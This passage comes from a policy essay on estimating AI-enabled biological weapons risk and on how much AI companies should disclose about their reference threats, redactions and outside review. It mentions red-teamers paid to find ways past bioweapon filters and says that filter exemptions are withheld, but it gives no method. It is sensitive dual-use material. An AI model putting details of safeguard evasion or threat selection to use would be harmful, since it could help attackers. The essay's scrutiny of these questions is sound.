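The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with both better protection against people bypassing models' safeguards and a legal requirement for suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The same model could therefore pose quite different risks depending on the defences around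 it.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' estimate of a 1.5% annual risk once AI reached that level may not apply today, because they may have imagined a later world in which AI had improved in many other ways too.

A second survey gives some reason to doubt the higher number. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and about the risk in 2028. The forecasters answered after o3's result, yet their median estimate of the risk was still 0.3%. The survey defined the harm slightly more broadly, as 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and explicitly included accidents.

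The forecasters had expected AI to help novices much more than it did. Their median predictions were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but about 7% and 5% did. After seeing the results, 65 forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

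Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a stronger result would change the risk. If 25% of the AI group succeeded in a repeat of the trial, compared with 5% of the internet group, the median estimate of the risk would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because forecasters thought other obstacles would remain. The forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

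| Estimate | Reference harm | Causes included | Annual chance without the AI ability | Annual chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | More than 10,000 deaths in three years | Deliberate attacks by up to five people | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Williams and colleagues | More than 100,000 deaths | Human-caused epidemics | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | Deliberate and accidental outbreaks | 0.3% | 0.7% |

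The last column can't be used to rank the estimates, because the three rows measure different things and each assumes a different AI ability. Righetti's harm threshold is the easiest to reach, but his baseline is the lowest, probably in part because he leaves out states, larger groups and accidents.

One group of forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, and a largely separate group overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory trial. Superforecasters came closest on the trial, while the virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference could be due to chance.

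### The dispute over hands-on skill

The virologists' error is relevant to an older disagreement about tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot that explains biology well may hardly change the chance of success if the main obstacle is a lack of this skill, but its advice could help a great deal if the main obstacle is something else.

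In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge and may create a "false sense of security". They point to a terrorist who succeeded at complex chemical work, and to scientists' efforts to document laboratory procedures in words. They also put questions to three AI models from 2024 and judged their technical guidance accurate. They conclude that these models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

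Their argument is a good reason not to assume that the need for tacit knowledge will always protect people. It is weaker evidence about the average chance of success. A case study chosen because someone succeeded can show that success is possible without showing how many similar people failed. The case also involved chemistry rather than biology, and accurate guidance doesn't prove that a novice could follow it.

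In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) agree with Pannu and colleagues that the early studies contain no clear evidence of a significant gain from AI over the internet. They also found no experiments linking better access to information with success at later stages, so they ask researchers to analyse the whole chain from intention to harm.

This is sound advice about method, and Righetti's model is one attempt to follow it. But the review's conclusion that current models posed no immediate risk applies only to the models of 2024 and rests on a few small studies, and a gap in the evidence doesn't mean that there is no effect.

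The later trials support Peppin and colleagues on the central point. Novices with AI improved far more on written and computer tasks than in the laboratory, so an evaluator can't assume that a gain in one setting means a similar gain in the other. The laboratory result also counts against the strongest version of Brent and McKelvey's claim, at least for novices using mid-2025 models over eight weeks. It doesn't refute their warning, because the trial was too small to exclude a substantial gain and had no participants with months of experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* presents their paper as a reply to this trial, but RAND published the paper in December 2025, before the trial was published.

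Righetti assumes that of the would-be attackers who put in a month of work, about 32% would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. If that is roughly right, a skill that takes a year to learn is a strong barrier, even though anyone could in principle learn it. AI could weaken that barrier by shortening the learning time, even if people still needed some practice.

NTI's *Risky Business* argues that automated platforms and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, are removing the need for years of hands-on training. The importance of hands-on skill is therefore uncertain and may change, so an evaluator should calculate the risk with both a small and a large gain from AI in laboratory work. If both estimates justify the same safeguards, the company can adopt them without first settling how much hands-on skill matters.

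### Errors to look for

Cautious evaluators sometimes choose a worst-case value for every input and multiply them. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of four independent inputs, each with a 10% chance of being at least three times its central estimate. Using the high value for all four makes the result 81 times the central estimate, but the chance that all four are that high is only 1 in 10,000. If the inputs follow lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values, the product has a 10% chance of exceeding 9 times the central estimate.

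Multiplying worst-case values is useful for ruling out a risk, since an evaluator can stop if even that product is negligible. But the product is a misleading estimate of the risk's size. Choosing a severe reference threat is a separate decision, and it is legitimate as long as the chance of success is estimated for that same threat.

Another mistake is to treat a test score, which is only the share of questions a chatbot answered correctly, as the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a chatbot scores 60% on virology questions and an evaluator enters 60% as the chance of success. With ten attempts a year at a threat that kills a million people, the evaluator would estimate six million expected deaths a year.

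Similarly, if novices' scores triple, an evaluator should not assume that the risk triples. The forecasters' answers about a fivefold laboratory gain suggest that the two need not rise in proportion.

A single number can also obscure wide disagreement and uncertainty. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, the median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so some of the agreement may reflect their influence on one another. Among Righetti's reviewers, the uncertainty spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

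The estimate also depends on whether an author reports the median or the average. Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 expected deaths are medians of his simulations, but an expected value is normally an average, which rare, enormous epidemics pull up. If his results roughly follow a lognormal curve, his intervals imply averages about four times as high, near 8,000 and 58,000. The AI abilities would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. This calculation is rough, but a government comparing the cost of safeguards with the lives they would save should use the average.

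Even a correct average doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A 2% annual chance of a million deaths and a certainty of 20,000 deaths every year have the same average, but they call for different preparations. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes levels of analysis that range from identifying a worst case to drawing a family of risk curves. Each curve gives the probability of different amounts of harm, and the spread between the curves shows how uncertain the analysts are.

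For Tarn fever, a company could estimate the annual chance of at least 10,000, 100,000 and a million deaths, with and without its model, and publish a range for each estimate. It could then revise those ranges after each new trial. Outsiders could see whether the evidence about the model had changed or only the assumptions about attackers.

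## What can be published about a reference threat

Outsiders can check an evaluator's assumptions about a disease or an attacker only if the evaluator publishes them, but a detailed reference threat may also be useful to someone planning an attack. Even if every fact in it is already public, it adds new information by showing which parts of a large literature the experts who wrote it consider most dangerous.

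A description can also create an attention hazard, the risk that publicity draws people to a harmful idea they would not otherwise have considered. A company that announced which kind of attack it considered easiest could do harm this way even if it gave no technical detail.

An evaluator has good reason to publish less at first, since it can add details later but can't withdraw them. But secrecy is also risky, because a company may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards if nobody finds the mistakes in its tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that the science of testing models is young and that companies sometimes test under severe time pressure before a release, so more public detail would let more experts find mistakes.

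The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts information from biological tests into what companies can tell the public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence about the effects of sharing it. This is a reasonable default, but the Forum's members are AI companies, which also have commercial reasons to disclose less.

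### Traits without names

An evaluator who describes a disease by its traits avoids pointing readers to a particular agent. Publishing broad traits adds little risk, since public-health researchers have discussed them openly for years.

Too much precision can undo this protection, because several numbers together can identify a disease that none of them identifies alone. For example, if the evaluator could have any of 40 diseases in mind, a narrow range for R0 might fit 12 of them, adding a narrow range for θ might leave four, and adding an exact case fatality might leave one. The evaluator can test a draft by asking a few experts to guess the agent, and widen the ranges if they guess correctly.

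If the evaluator doesn't name the agent, readers can't easily judge whether any real agent could have all these traits, or whether the tests suit the agent the evaluator had in mind. They could therefore fail to notice that the threat is so extreme that every model would pass.

### Proxy tasks and withheld questions

With a proxy task, nobody has to carry out the dangerous work or write it down. But outsiders need to see the argument that connects the proxy to the threat before they can trust the result. This argument may be the sensitive part, because it identifies the skills that attackers lack.

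Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a test about engineering harmless biological agents. Anthropic uses the test as a proxy for work on novel weapons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%, while people with doctorates scored 14%. Anthropic calls the test a weak signal and says it is unclear how the scores relate to its thresholds. Without that warning, readers could easily take the gap in scores as strong evidence of danger.

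Evaluators can also publish a test but hold back some of its contents. Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for one of the three tasks in ABC-Bench. They acknowledged the attention hazard of publishing at all, but judged that the benefits of systematic testing outweighed it, partly because the tasks cover abilities already documented in public literature. That reason applies less well to the task whose prompt they withheld, since they say no published method exists for it.

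Withholding a prompt also helps keep it out of future models' training data, where it could spoil the test. But other researchers can't rerun the task exactly, or judge whether its wording led several models to refuse. They can compare the published scores, but they have to trust Liu and colleagues that the task was fair.

### Redacted risk reports

Anthropic's policy lists four main reasons for removing material from a public risk report: legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. The company promises to disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each.

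Several footnotes in the February report state that Anthropic removed content "for public safety considerations". One subsection contains only a notice of its removal, and an entire appendix is missing. Anthropic lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from its models, and the seventh is blank.

Most of the marked gaps in the biological sections concern safeguards, such as exemptions from Anthropic's filters. Withholding these details makes sense because they could help someone get past the filters. Most of the discussion of the threat remains readable, but readers can't tell whether the seventh route is minor or the one that worries Anthropic most.

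Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed detailed threat models showing which kinds of AI help would matter most for novel weapons. Readers who find no detailed description of a novel threat in the report might otherwise assume that Anthropic has one and is keeping it confidential. Companies should always make clear whether they are withholding a description or don't have one, because outside review can help only if there is a description to read.

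### Review by vetted outsiders

A reviewer who reads the full text can judge whether the missing parts matter. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has done this for Anthropic, though not for biology. In a pilot review, METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions, obtained further non-public evidence, and found the redactions justified on balance. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make the revisions to the public report anticipated in the updated review, so this kind of scrutiny can change what the public reads.

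METR has also reviewed several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier reviews. The report covered the risk from companies' internal use of AI, but a similar process could work for biological reference threats.

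Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on redactions without revealing their contents. Reviewers should describe the general scope of the redactions and say whether they agree with the stated reasons, whether the balance with the public interest is reasonable, and whether any redaction bears on their disagreements with the report. The last point is probably the most useful to the public, who can then tell whether a dispute depends on evidence they haven't seen.

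However, the policy does not guarantee an outside review for biology. Anthropic must arrange one only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess the conclusions. A report that covers no such model could therefore omit nearly everything about a biological threat without requiring a review.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 risk report, which contains a redacted incident. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thinks the Trust should at least request one next time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the risk reports a gain in transparency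 but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

The risk of leaks is a weak argument against adding a few reviewers. Anthropic commits to sharing its unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. It also pays outsiders to look for ways past its filters and gives them eight harmful biological questions to try. They sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic reports an average of more than 100 active participants a month.

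Government institutes may be able to see more than private reviewers. Anthropic's policy lets the company withhold text from reviewers when the law forbids sharing it, but institute staff with security clearances might be able to read some of that text. An institute could also compare several companies' confidential reference threats and report whether one had chosen a much harder threat than the others.

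The public then has to trust the institute as well as the company, and the institute may not be able to explain its reasons. The CDC's bioterrorism list had the same problem, since some of the experts who worked on it had seen classified intelligence.

### Biosecurity data levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) offers a parallel. It proposes restricting newly created data about pathogens according to five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. The levels are meant to stop AI models from gaining dangerous abilities by training on such data, without restricting most biological research.

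Restrictions increase with the data's expected contribution to pandemic risk. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Data relevant to animal pandemics has a lower level than data about viruses likely to infect people, and data relevant to human pandemics has the highest level. Researchers would need managed access at level 1, accredited identities at level 2, approval for their intended use at level 3 and advance screening at level 4.

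At the two highest levels, researchers would run their software on the data inside a secure computing environment and could take out only results that had passed a check. A company could similarly let reviewers examine a confidential reference threat on the company's machines and take away only their conclusions.

The proposed rules for running the system would also suit reference threats. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They point out that researchers who request genetic data from existing US committees can wait months for a decision. They would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because sharing that data quickly can save lives.

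The parallel is limited, since the levels apply to data used to train models and a reference threat is a document that people read. Bloomfield and colleagues also present the levels as hypotheses to test. They assume that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the related ability, and accept that the levels would need revision if models could learn the same things from less sensitive data.

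### A minimum public description

An evaluator can safely publish enough for outsiders to question the main choices. For Tarn fever, it might look like this:

| Item | Public entry |
|---|---|
| Harm floor | At least a million deaths within a year |
| Actor | Up to five people with undergraduate science degrees and a small budget |
| Comparison without AI | The same people with the internet but no generative AI |
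| Broad traits | Respiratory; R0 of 2.5 to 3.5; θ of 0.3 to 0.5; no authorised vaccine |
| Kinds of test | Written virology questions and a trial of harmless laboratory tasks |
| Decision rule | Stronger safeguards unless the trial rules out a doubling of the success rate |
| Date | 1 October 2026, before testing began; next review due in October 2027 |
| Review of the rest | Two named experts read the full version and found no omission that would change the conclusion |

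The table would not help anyone cause an outbreak, but it gives readers enough detail to object that the harm floor is too high, or that a group with more laboratory experience is a greater worry. The confidential version would contain any agent's name, the reasoning about which missing skills hold attackers back, the most sensitive test questions and any known weaknesses in the safeguards.

Companies already publish some decision rules without the sensitive material behind them. In one trial, Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to plan a difficult virology task with a model's help. It would consider the concern ruled out if the plans averaged at least 1.8 critical failures, and they averaged 5.6. Without seeing the plans, readers can tell that the result was well above the threshold, but not whether 1.8 was the right threshold or what counted as a critical failure. A reviewer with access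 to the plans should address both points.

The public version can be short. The reporting template by McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, is three pages long and focuses on test results, so a company could attach a one-page description of the reference threat.

### The risk of hidden changes

Even with this minimum in place, a company could change its threshold by editing the confidential part. Suppose a model crosses the threshold when the company tests it against Tarn fever, and the company then replaces Tarn fever with a disease that has the same death toll and broad traits but is much harder to make. The next model may stay below the threshold even if it is more capable, with no change to the public wording.

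Publishing the wording at least lets outsiders see when it changes. For example, the marked-up policy versions in Anthropic's public log show that its novel-weapons threshold changed in May 2026 from helping threat actors to replacing scarce experts. The log has no marked-up version for the complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026.

The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 report, the company's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The February wording required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the current wording requires only comparable damage. This change made the threshold easier to reach, though it became harder to reach in another respect. Outsiders can't tell from the wording alone whether the models would have met the old threshold, because that depends on which threats Anthropic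 had in mind.

A company can make hidden changes to its threat description detectable without publishing it in full. Before testing, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the document. Changing even one word would change the code, and if the document includes a long random string, nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code. A reviewer can later recalculate the code to confirm that the company used the same description throughout, but would still have to judge whether the description was a good one.

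If a company has good reason to change the description, such as a change in defences, it should test the next model against both versions. A reviewer who has read both can then say whether the change made the threshold harder to reach.

Companies can fairly reply that they need room to revise their thresholds as they learn more. GovAI similarly argues, in discussing Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. This is a good defence only of changes made openly. GovAI is also concerned that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which they could do unnoticed if the parts they changed had never been public.
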